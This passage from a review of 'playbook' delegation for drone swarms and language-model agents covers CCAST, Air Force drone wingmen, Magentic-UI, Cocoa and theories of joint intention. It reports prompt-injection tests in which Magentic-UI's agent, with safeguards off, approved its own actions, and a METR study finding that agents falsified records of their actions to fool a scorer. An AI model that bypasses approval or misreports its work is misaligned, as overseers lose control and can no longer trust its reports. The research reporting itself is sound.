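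Other people also did much of the work. Staff changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the dispatcher. A team member made some of the tactical decisions, telling the commander which parts of the plan to launch and which buildings to inspect. Northrop Grumman's team divided the job more formally. Its swarm commander kept track of the situation without giving the swarm direct orders, an operator turned the mission plan into tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" looked after individual vehicles and the network.

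Stress raises the heart rate, so the estimates of physical workload were probably too high on the visitors' day. The estimates used an average value for visual workload, which may be too low for someone searching a crowded virtual town. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. The neural networks were originally trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, well below the estimated average of 47, so the system didn't understate the workload they felt.

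It is also unclear how well the missions went. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed them successfully. Walker and colleagues write only that the commander generally achieved "at least some of the scenario objectives" each time. Neither paper gives a score for each mission, so readers can't tell whether the commander's workload stayed manageable because the tactics worked well or because some objectives went undone.

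In the final shift, the two commanders divided the town between them and called out before sending vehicles near the boundary. One found the work easier than usual, and the other found it harder because of the extra talking. A tactic showed what the vehicles were doing but did not record the goal. If one commander sent five drones to building 7, the other could see the inspection but had to guess or ask what it was for. Walker and colleagues suggest grouping tactics under a stated goal, so that a second commander could take over without a long explanation.

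### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft while flying their own jets, although pilots have much less attention to spare than a commander in a quiet room. The plan is close to what Miller's group had in mind in 2002. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that two designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The Air Force wants them to enter service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air, and pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 are due to follow.

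During the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside both drone designs without giving them orders, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. In early October, an F-22 pilot became the first fighter pilot to direct one of the drones, a YFQ-44A, the test version of the Fury. The Air Force said that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives". Software aboard the drone interpreted them and carried them out in real time, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The drone performed maneuvers and simulated combat tasks.

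Work with other aircraft has also contributed to the program. Trevithick cites a mock combat mission in which a pilot controlled an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, from the cockpit of an F-22, and a demonstration of an AI-enabled drone controller for the F-35. Developers have focused on touchscreen tablets as the pilot's interface, but they have much debated what should eventually replace or supplement them.

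In November 2026, several Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practiced air combat tactics using software from the company Shield AI, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). The flight is evidence of what the drones can do together, but a pilot would still need a convenient way to command them to do it.

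### Plays or simpler orders?

The public evidence doesn't show whether the F-22 pilot was calling stored plays. "High-level directives" does suggest that the pilot wasn't steering the drone by hand, but at least three kinds of order could fit the description:

| Kind of order | Example | What the pilot can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple command | Fly to this point and circle | The drone does this one thing, then needs another order |
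| Stored play | Scout this area, staying below the clouds | The drone uses a method the pilot has seen in training |
| Goal | Find out what is in this area | The drone may use any method its software comes up with |

The difference matters more than usual here because a drone that does something unexpected may be flying fast and close to the pilot. To tell which kind the Air Force is using, outsiders would need to know whether each directive has a fixed definition that pilots learn in advance, what a pilot can add to it, and how the drone responds if it can't comply.

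The October flight also involved only one drone. According to Trevithick, past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and the Air Force's current plan is unclear. A pilot can direct one drone with simple commands but would probably be overwhelmed directing eight that way, so the need for plays will grow with the number of drones.

### The Air Force's warning about overload

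On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned at a training and simulation conference that operators already face a "massive cognitive load". He said that once the new drones and their sensors are connected, the Air Force will "risk drowning people in the data" if it isn't careful. He wanted pilots to have something like a smartphone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He was judging systems still in development and gave no workload measurements.

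Plays would address only part of Cropsey's concern. They reduce the number of orders a pilot has to give, but he was mostly worried about how much information comes back. A pilot could send eight drones to scout an area with one tap and then receive eight sets of sensor reports.

CCAST's designers had the same problem on the ground, where the interface typically received hundreds of updates a second. They hid unimportant tags, showed others only when the commander moved closer, and used sound alerts sparingly because constant announcements became a distraction. The filtering helps only if the designers guess correctly what the operator will need. Someone who has called a play to scout a road, for example, may want to know about a blocked bridge but not about every parked car. The play could specify which findings the drones should report immediately and which can wait.

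Cropsey also wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulators before people fly real aircraft. Simulators would be a good place to compare simple commands with plays while pilots fly their own jets and manage one, three or eight drones. The simulations could also include the radio failures and broken vehicles that gave CCAST's commanders so much trouble.

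## Reusable plans for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser. An office worker with eight agents could easily run short of attention, as could a fighter pilot directing eight drones. Starting many agents at once is easy, and Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, think the main limit is people's ability to oversee them all. Several groups have therefore given users plans that they can read, edit and sometimes keep for later. These plans resemble plays, except that a language model usually writes them, in ordinary prose.

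### Planning a task with Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. A lead agent called the Orchestrator responds to a user's request with a plan, or with a question if the request is unclear. Each step of the plan has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. For a request to make a spreadsheet of recent papers, a web-browsing agent finds the papers in the first step and a coding agent creates the file in the second.

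The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or describe a change and let the Orchestrator redo the plan. Nothing starts until the user accepts the plan. Editing is useful when the user has information that the agent lacks, for instance that only the manufacturer's website sells the right laptop charger.

During the run, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still works. If the plan has failed, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. The user can also pause the run, change the remaining steps, or temporarily take over the browser. The Orchestrator can assign a step to the user, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

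Magentic-UI requires separate approval for some actions. Its developers sorted actions by whether the user could undo them. Scrolling goes ahead automatically, while uploading a file always requires permission. Clicking a button can have almost any effect, so a language model determines whether a click needs permission. NASA's working agreements set the machine's authority for each step of a play, whereas Magentic-UI sets it for each action. Magentic-UI can therefore still pause for approval during a step that looked harmless in the plan if that step leads to a purchase.

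Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, such as web pages containing instructions meant to hijack the agent. None worked with the normal safeguards on. With the safeguards off, the researchers got the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, so requiring approval protects the user only if the agent can't access that interface.

### Storing a finished plan

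After a task, the user can press "Learn Plan". A language model then reads the record of the run, including the user's corrections, and writes a plan for similar tasks. The model is instructed to give the most direct route and include useful details such as web addresses, but to leave out the answer itself. The plan goes into a gallery, where the user can edit it or run it again.

The user can also attach a saved plan to a new request, so a plan for reporting on papers about agents can guide a report on another subject. If automatic retrieval is on, the software searches for saved plans on similar topics, and a language model picks the most relevant one or none. The Orchestrator uses the chosen plan as a hint when it writes the new one.

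Saving a plan this way doesn't require a programmer, unlike adding a play to the Honeywell prototype. But a play's writers decide which parts are fixed and which can vary, while a language model has to infer this from a single run. If the agent bought from a particular shop only because the usual one was closed, the saved plan may send it back to that shop next time. The Orchestrator can also adapt a retrieved plan, so the user can be less sure of getting the same method twice.

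### Dividing the steps in Cocoa

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which scientists plan research tasks with an agent. A scientist highlights an open question, and the agent proposes several plans. The chosen plan appears in the document as a bulleted list, and each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the scientist. For example, the agent might search for papers and the scientist pick the best ones before the agent summarizes them.

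The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and the software pauses at the researcher's own steps. The researcher can correct the result of a step, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the software replaces them.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat window with the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat window), but the two didn't differ significantly in ease of use or general usefulness. The plans contained 86 completed steps, and users made 28 edits to steps and reassigned 15.

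In these 90-minute sessions, most people gave every step to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves, such as close reading and strategic decisions. One participant often kept the last step of a plan because they didn't trust the agent with the project's main innovation, which nobody had tried before. A short trial may therefore not show how people will divide the work once they know the system.

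Cocoa writes a new plan for each question and doesn't offer a library of named plans. It is more like the Honeywell screen for filling in a plan than a complete playbook.

### A separate origin

Both teams seem to have arrived at editable plans without knowing about playbooks. Neither cites Miller or Parasuraman, though they cite each other. Feng and colleagues modeled Cocoa on computational notebooks, in which data scientists write a program in small blocks and can run one block at a time. Mozannar and colleagues cite some related research from the 1990s and early 2000s, including work on adjustable autonomy and SharedPlans, a theory of how agents plan together.

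Reusable plans for language-model agents have some of the same problems as earlier playbook systems. Long lists of steps take too much effort to review, so Mozannar and colleagues suggest arranging plans in a hierarchy. One Cocoa user asked for plans nested inside other plans. Miller's group had built its shared task model as a hierarchy by 2002.

### Testing Magentic-UI with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of a user's help by having another language model play the user. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing, reading files and running code. The simulated user commented on plans and helped when the agents got stuck.

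| Simulated user | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o, with notes on how to solve each question | 51.9% |

The agents asked the stronger model for help on only 4.3 percent of questions, and the model with notes on 10 percent. The researchers conclude that even light feedback from people could improve results considerably.

The scores are weaker evidence for that than they appear. When o4-mini ran the agents itself, with no user, they got 42.5 percent on a separate set of GAIA questions. So a smarter user seems to have helped about as much as a smarter agent would have.

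The other simulated user had a plan written by a person, which often contained the answer. The researchers told the model playing this user not to reveal the answer, and it rarely did so while the agents were working. But it supplied a final answer on the 18 percent of questions where the agents produced none. The total gain was about 22 points, so much of it could have come from the user already having the answer.

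In a separate study, 12 real people used Magentic-UI for an hour. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, but some found that changes they made during a run had no effect. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study left out saved plans, the feature most like a playbook, because it was too short to test them. The simulated users didn't test them either.

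### Does editing a plan help?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

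| Tasks completed correctly | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan left as written | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The overall differences were not significant, partly because editing helped with one task and hurt another. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. The task always failed when people couldn't edit the plan. Editing raised the success rate only to 10 to 13 percent, because most people didn't fix the problem.

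The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and success was lower with editing (75 to 82 percent) than without it (89 to 95 percent). Goodrich and colleagues had found a similar effect when people redrew robot paths that software had already planned well.

Checking the agent's actions helped most when the task was to plan a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got 3 to 6 percent of trips right when it acted alone, compared with 22 or 23 percent when users checked its actions.

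He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half the answers were calibrated in every group. Trusting all six original plans would have given the same score, and many participants came close to doing so. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed plan. Editing didn't improve participants' judgment, but it increased their mental load and lowered their confidence in the plans.

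GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, and current models make fewer mistakes. This could make routine editing less worthwhile, since people would more often be editing plans that were already good. The remaining flaws might also be harder to spot.

### Skill files and agents that delegate

A skill file is a written procedure that an agent loads when relevant, such as a company's instructions for preparing an expense report. It resembles a play whose `APPLICABLE` line is written in prose. The soccer software could test whether the ball was in a corner, but an agent has to judge whether a procedure suits the job. It may overlook the right file or load the wrong one, and the user may never learn which one it used. Because the agent chooses the procedure, skill files are more like adaptive automation than a playbook, from which the operator selects the play.

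Agents can also write such files themselves. *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled 4 to 16 simulated robot arms using camera images. The 36 tasks included building pictures from colored cubes and passing long timbers from arm to arm. In the most flexible setup, one agent starts with all the arms and can hand some of them to copies of itself, called delegates. Each delegate begins with the first agent's full history, so it needs no briefing, and it returns its arms when it finishes.

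OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 28 tasks this way and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 27, while four other models completed at most three each. GPT-6.1 Sol took 3.5 hours on a typical task, and about a third of its steps failed at least once.

Delegation mainly saved time. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 27 to 29 tasks whether it worked as one agent or several. On the largest teams, a typical task took a single agent 22 hours and a controller with one worker per arm 5.5 hours. The controller arrangement used nearly twice as much text input as the flexible one, partly because the agents exchanged so many messages. But an efficient agent may need to delegate less. Opus 5.5 did not delegate in 20 of the 36 tasks, and its total time was less than half that of GPT-6.1 Sol working alone.

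The agents could write lessons in a shared skill file as they worked. The file started empty in every run, so later teams couldn't use lessons from earlier ones. Fan and colleagues didn't test the same system without the skill file, so its contribution is unknown. A shared file helps only if agents learn something worth recording, and the weaker models rarely changed their approach after repeated failures. One robot arm controlled by a DeepSeek model failed 51 grasps in a row.

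### Plans that no planner has checked

People and agents can write plans for almost anything in prose. A plan could include finding a hotel that seems quiet, a step that would be hard to define in the Honeywell task model. But a prose plan can look complete when it is impossible to carry out. Before takeoff, the Honeywell planner would reject a target beyond an aircraft's range. Magentic-UI has no equivalent check, so the user has to notice the problem or wait for the run to fail.

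Even a good prose plan can fail when the agent turns it into actions. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 tasks whose plans had the highest quality rating still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action. An HTN planner avoids the second problem because its finished plans contain only executable actions.

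He and colleagues took their approach partly from "LLM-modulo" planning, in which a language model drafts a plan and a reliable planner works on it. They replaced the planner with a person. Many people trusted the flawed plans, so software is probably a better choice wherever it can check them.

### From spoken orders to vehicle tasks

Recent work on vehicles often limits the language model to interpreting orders. In the drone system described in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the instructions, while separate planners choose the places to visit and the waypoints. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division for spoken orders to a drone swarm. It uses a small model running locally, since a larger one in a distant data center might respond too slowly. The model turns the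 transcribed speech into a structured order with targets and constraints, but doesn't issue flight commands because its mistakes could cause a crash.

Suppose an operator says, "Get someone round the back of building seven, and stay low." In an invented format, the order might become:

```
task       watch building
target     building 7, back
altitude   low (no figure given)
aircraft   not stated
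route      not stated
```

This is close to calling a play with two stipulations. The blanks matter because a model that invents an aircraft or a route adds requirements that the operator never gave. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for bringing spacecraft together in orbit, instructs its model to extract only what the operator stated, keep the stated phases in order and leave the rest of the mission open. If the result fails verification, the software reports the failure to the model, which still has the original command and its previous answer to work from. Miller's early playbooks also accepted partial plans, but users had to build those plans from menus.

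*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for underwater vehicles that gives language models more of the work. It combines several models with an ontology, which supplies facts about the domain. The models identify the type of mission, judge whether the vehicle can do it, plan it and run it in simulation. The second step brings back a feasibility check, but a language model can misjudge feasibility even when all its facts are right. The operator can take part in the planning and execution.

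Language models may make spoken commands more practical than they were in IMPACT, because operators no longer have to stick to set phrases. Transcription errors remain a problem: if the speech software transcribes "seven" as "eleven", the language model can produce a valid order for the wrong building. The operator could catch the mistake by checking the target on a map, provided the order is held for confirmation, as it was in IMPACT.

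## How much of an operator's intent a play conveys

A drone can carry out an order exactly and still do something its operator didn't want. In 2014 Miller asked how far calling a play protects against this, and he was more cautious than in his earlier work.

### The call as a contract

Calling a play tells the subordinate what the supervisor intends. It also forms a contract, in which the supervisor promises not to blame a subordinate who stays "within the space I have delegated to you". In return, the supervisor gets a standard for judging the work. If the result is wrong, the supervisor can ask whether the subordinate heard the order, understood its terms as the supervisor did, and was able to carry it out. Depending on the answer, the supervisor might repeat the order, clarify the play's definition or choose another vehicle.

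Miller connects this to John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. A supervisor has to guess less about what a subordinate wants than people do when they work with a stranger, because a subordinate's job is to follow instructions, and the play spells those out.

The expectations a play creates also help determine what the subordinate should report. Miller gives the example of an anesthesiologist who supervises several people at once. The anesthesiologist reviews their plans at the start and hears occasional updates, but lets them interrupt only for a large departure from the plan. In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) likewise argues against designers who want fully "transparent" automation, because an operator who knew everything the machines were doing, and why, would save no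 effort.

Miller thinks the contract does not make the subordinate responsible for noticing when an order fails to express what the supervisor wants or would have harmful results, though it is helpful if the subordinate does. The operator, who may have had five seconds to choose a play, therefore bears the risk of choosing badly.

### The backplane

A football captain who calls a Hail Mary doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, even though shooting them might help the pass succeed and the rule book probably doesn't mention guns. The players interpret the call using what they know of the rules of football and of the society they live in. These unstated rules form the backplane of the call. Without a backplane, the captain would have to foresee everything that could go wrong, and giving an order would take as much work as writing a program.

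The backplane can also give a subordinate a reason to depart from the play. A quarterback who can't get the pass away may run with the ball, because the team wants to gain ground however it can. The run is no longer a Hail Mary, but Miller considers it good play. It is hard to reconcile with the contract, since the quarterback has left the delegated space and has no promise of protection from blame if the run fails. At other times the subordinate should question the order before acting, and Miller imagines one replying, "I can do that but I may not come back."

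Some machines already have a small backplane. Oil refineries and nuclear plants have fail-safe behaviors that apply regardless of what the controller orders. Many drones return to a set point if they lose their control signal. They also give an alert at "bingo" fuel, the level at which they need to head home. Miller wanted playbooks to make more use of such rules, for example by warning a pilot before a play starts that it will take the aircraft down to bingo fuel.

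A sensible default can still be wrong for a particular mission. If a drone returns to a hidden patrol's truck when it loses its signal, it could lead the enemy to the patrol. Kasmier and colleagues note that the rules attached to a role may exist only in people's minds or, for machines, in software. An operator can't easily inspect that software during a mission, and may assume it contains rules that nobody programmed. Miller accepts that delegation will therefore still produce surprises in any moderately complex system.

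### When a plan outlives its purpose

A subordinate who receives a plan has to follow it "regardless of outcome", as Miller put it. This can go wrong with the earlier "Watch Building" play. Suppose a soldier calls the play because a suspected bomb-maker is inside and the soldier wants to know where he goes next. After 20 minutes the suspect drives away in a van, but the two aircraft keep watching the front and back of the house for another 40 minutes, and the software records a success. The version using the army's vocabulary didn't allow the aircraft to leave early.

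Other kinds of instruction would have had different results:

| Instruction | Order | What the aircraft should do when the van leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Watch this building for an hour | Stay |
| Goal | Find out where this man goes | Follow the van or find another way to track him |
| Negative constraint | Don't lose sight of this man | Keep him in view, or report that they can't |
| Policy | Tracking the man is worth 0.8, watching the building 0.2 | Choose the option with the highest score |

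Under the policy, keeping both aircraft at the building scores 0.2, and sending both after the van scores 0.8. If one aircraft can watch half the building for half the points, splitting up scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so one should follow the van and the other should stay at the building. This is probably what the soldier would have wanted, but somebody had to choose the numbers beforehand.

The goal has a different weakness, which is that it allows any method, including flying so low behind the van that the driver notices. The constraint may work best combined with the play. When the van leaves, the aircraft can't both stay for the hour and keep the man in view, so the software has to report the conflict, and the soldier learns that something has changed.

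A play could also include its own purpose, but the stated objective of "Watch Building" is just an hour's surveillance. Software that compared the flight with that objective would detect no problem. A more specific objective wouldn't fit every use of the play, because another soldier might call it to protect the people inside. The soldier would therefore have to supply the reason when calling the play. Otherwise, even the monitoring that Miller wanted for missions in progress couldn't check the flight against that reason.

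### Joint intentions

Computer scientists and philosophers have studied a similar problem among people who act together as equals. Cohen and Levesque (1991) point out in *Teamwork* that cars in ordinary traffic coordinate their movements without forming a team. Drivers who set off as a convoy, however, seem to act as a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) try to define the difference in *On Acting Together*.

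In one example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. The plan can fail even if each driver intends to carry it out and knows that the other does too. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he can abandon the plan and speed off. If B recognizes the road, he can pull over to enjoy the view without telling A. Even considerate drivers can fail, because each has to allow for such private discoveries by the other. If B stops with engine trouble, A might assume that B now knows the way and drive on.

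Levesque and colleagues therefore define a "joint persistent goal". Two agents have one, to bring about a result *p* for a reason *q*, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they both want *p*.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it can never become true, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as at least a "weak goal".

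Mutual belief means that both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. An agent with a weak goal either still wants *p*, or has privately found that *p* is finished or impossible and wants the other agent to know. So when B recognizes the road, he has to signal before he turns off.

A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to perform an action together while mutually believing throughout that both parties are doing it. This helps explain why people say "ready" and "uh-huh" while working together. It also explains why contracts have concrete deliverables, since a party has to finish the work and show that it is finished.

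The theory assumes that the agents can always eventually agree about the result, but a drone with a jammed radio can't always do so. The reason *q* can include an expiry date, which lets agents stop without reaching agreement. The `TIMEOUT` line in a soccer play similarly lets the robots stop after 15 seconds without discussing whether the attack has failed.

### SharedPlans

Levesque and colleagues criticized an early version of a rival theory, SharedPlans, for allowing the kind of private discovery that breaks up the convoy. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, present a revised version. For a group to have a collaborative plan:

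- its members must mutually believe in a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete;
- each must intend that the whole action succeed;
- each must intend that the others succeed in their parts;
- individuals or subgroups must have plans for those parts.

In the main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she has to believe that he has one and can follow it. Intending that Dan succeed with the lasagna keeps her from using the only lasagna pan and gives her a reason to help him. If she intended only that dinner succeed, she could still use the pan, since Dan could make spaghetti instead.

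This protection depends on what Kate knows. If she doesn't realize that the lasagna needs mushrooms, she may use them all in the appetizer. Requiring the cooks to share every detail would take an enormous amount of communication, so Grosz and Kraus leave designers to decide how much group members should tell one another, depending partly on how much harm a conflict would do. In their theory, the need to communicate follows from the members' commitment to the group's work, so they don't list it as a separate condition.

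Grosz and Kraus treat contractors differently. If Kate and Dan are renovating their house and pay a contractor to refinish the floors, they intend for the contractor to succeed, but the contractor doesn't have to care whether they finish the house.

### Partner or contractor?

Neither theory excludes machines. Grosz and Kraus wrote their conditions as a specification for people who design computer agents, and Levesque and colleagues had robots in mind as well as people. A machine could qualify if its stored goals and beliefs affected its behavior in the right way. Existing playbooks come close on some conditions:

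| Condition | Closest equivalent in a playbook | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual belief in the method | Shared task model and a display of the plan | The software can't tell whether the operator has understood the play |
| Making success or failure known | Alerts about delays and impossible plans | Alerts for anything the designers didn't think to monitor |
| Stopping when the reason no longer holds | A time limit, or cancellation by the operator | A record of why the operator called the play |
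| Intending that the partner succeed | Checks for conflicts over aircraft and fuel | Concern for the operator's wider task |

A machine with good alerts will usually behave as a committed partner would, except when it has useful information but no rule for reporting it. Suppose the drone's software recognizes that a man has left the building and labels him on the video. A partner who knew why the soldier was watching would report this at once, but a drone whose only alerts concern fuel and arrival times would keep circling without alerting the soldier.

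A machine running a play is therefore more like the floor contractor than like Dan, a comparison that fits Miller's description of delegation as a contract. A contractor is often good enough if the client monitors the work, but an operator usually calls a play to be free to look at something else.

Joint commitment would also place a duty on the operator. If the soldier hears by radio that the police have arrested the bomb-maker, he or she should tell the aircraft to stop. A busy operator can easily forget, and the two aircraft will then be unavailable to anyone else until the hour is up.

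### How well people understand their commanders

Human subordinates share far more background knowledge with their superiors than machines do with their operators, but they still often misjudge what their superiors want. The US Army asks commanders to write a statement of intent so that subordinates can adapt when a plan stops working. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* reports a study of how well this works in four active-duty battalions.

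Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write company orders and brief them back. The researchers then gave each company commander two reports of how the battle had developed. In one, the company could no longer carry out its mission but could still help achieve the battalion's larger objectives. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The statements of intent contained enough information to guide a response to both.

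The battalion commanders described how they expected their subordinates to respond, then judged the actual responses. They found a match in 17 of 32 cases, or 53 percent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In three more, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, only 11 of 32 matched, or 34 percent.

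With so few cases, the true rate for similar officers could plausibly be much higher or lower. The study also doesn't show how often subordinates misunderstand ordinary orders, because the researchers chose situations that the plan no longer covered. But those are the situations for which commanders write statements of intent.

Company commanders who matched their superior's intent started by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who didn't match the intent generally didn't mention the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the battalion's larger goals. Others wouldn't act without more information, or proposed moves they had no time to make. The company commanders had served under their superiors for between a week and 21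 months, and there was no sign in the data that longer service helped.

Some pairs of officers also disagreed about the meaning of military terms such as "delay". A shared task model should reduce such disagreements, since the play has one stored definition, but it can't eliminate them because the operator may misremember that definition.

A playbook would also respond differently to Shattuck's two reports. If a play became impossible, a well-designed planner would report that, and if the play finished early, the vehicles would probably wait. They wouldn't infer the commander's intent incorrectly, because they wouldn't infer it at all. But the operator would have to decide how to handle every unexpected event, and if several things went wrong together, a dozen vehicles could need decisions at once.

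### Ranking the operator's priorities

Operators could reduce the number of questions by stating more of their priorities. Michael Schneider and Michael Miller (a different researcher from Christopher Miller) proposed a way to represent them in Schneider and Miller (2018), *Operationalized Intent for Communication in Human-Agent Teams*. According to Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, its core is a hierarchy of "quality goals" and a list of constraints on how the machine carries out the work. Quality goals concern how to do a job. For the watch on the building, an operator might rank them like this:

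1. Keep the occupants from hearing the aircraft.
2. Keep both doors in view.
3. Save fuel.
4. Stay out of the way of other aircraft.

If the wind drops and the engines become easier to hear, the software can infer that the aircraft should move back, even if that makes the picture slightly worse. Without the ranking, it would have no basis for that choice.

A ranking is quicker to give than numerical weights, but it doesn't show how much of the view the operator would give up for a little less noise. If the software always puts the top goal first, it might move the aircraft so far away that nobody can make out the doors. A constraint, such as a minimum picture quality, would prevent this.

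The software can also estimate the ranking instead of asking for it. Schneider, in *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests*, describes a program that does this by combining many decision trees. It predicted operators' rankings more accurately than a baseline derived from how operators varied in each situation. The estimates improved with explicit communication from the operator and with information about who the operator was. The second improvement suggests that people have different priorities in the same situation, in which case a standard play will suit some better than others.

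A fairly accurate estimate can still contain a serious mistake. Four goals form six pairs, and an estimate that swaps only the top two goals still orders five of the pairs correctly. In this example, the aircraft would then prioritize the view over silence and might be heard by the occupants. Estimation also gives the machine more of the authority that adaptable automation is meant to leave with the operator. Displaying the estimated ranking and letting the operator correct it would be safer. *Assessing Quality Goal Rankings as a Method for Communicating Operator Intent* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2023) examines rankings as a means of communication.

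But even a perfect ranking wouldn't have made the aircraft follow the van. It helps them watch the building well, and the soldier no longer needs the building watched.

### The interdependence objection

Better orders may not be enough if the operator and the machine also depend on each other during the work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that designers have focused too much on dividing tasks and deciding how independent a machine should be. They criticize levels of autonomy and supervisory control without mentioning playbooks, but their objection applies to any playbook in which the operator gives an order and then leaves the machine to finish.

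Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence. A hard dependence makes an action possible, as when a drone can't proceed without approval. A soft dependence is optional but useful, as when someone mentions that they are running late, warns a colleague to watch their step, or points out that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think this optional support separates great teams from good ones.

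Giving a machine more independence can remove useful interactions between it and the operator. Suppose software that used to list options when asked now picks one by itself. The operator can no longer decide when it should choose or see the alternatives. If the operator knew that one of them was much better, the team can no longer use that knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues look for such losses by listing what each party does at every step and what it needs from the other. For instance, a person who has to approve an action needs to know the machine's reasons and how confident it is, while the machine needs information about whom to inform and when. They present this method as a guide for designers but report no experiment showing that it produces better teams.

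Miller's account of delegation partly answers this problem, because delegating doesn't have to mean leaving the machine alone. A supervisor can adjust a play, negotiate over it, review the plan and be told about deviations. IMPACT and NASA's ground station already allowed some of this.

This reply is more convincing about steering the machine than about getting help from it. Under "Watch Building", rain counts as a deviation only once the camera can no longer see the doors. A good colleague would mention the rain sooner, so that the soldier could send someone on foot. But if a dozen machines gave such early warnings, their operator might spend too much time listening to them.

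The disagreement depends on how often useful information falls outside what a play's writers thought to monitor, and how much of the operator's attention hearing the rest would take. The trials of playbooks mostly measured speed, workload and task scores, so they don't settle this. Writers could still use Johnson and colleagues' method, listing what the operator and the machine will need from each other at each step of a play. For "Watch Building", this would probably have led them to ask why the soldier was watching.

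### Honest subordinates

A machine's reports are useful only if they are honest. Miller assumed in 2014 that machines, "to date at least", never deliberately mislead supervisors into thinking that they are following instructions while they pursue other ends. That assumption is still reasonable for a planner that fills in stored templates, but not for every language-model agent. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agents. It found that agents in a cybersecurity test had tried to make illegitimate results look legitimate, partly by falsifying records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. This figure is approximate because the investigators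 had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents in the test were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a human supervisor, so the case doesn't directly contradict Miller. But a supervisor who was busy elsewhere would rely on the same kind of records to check whether a subordinate had kept to the contract, so those records should come from a system that the subordinate can't alter.
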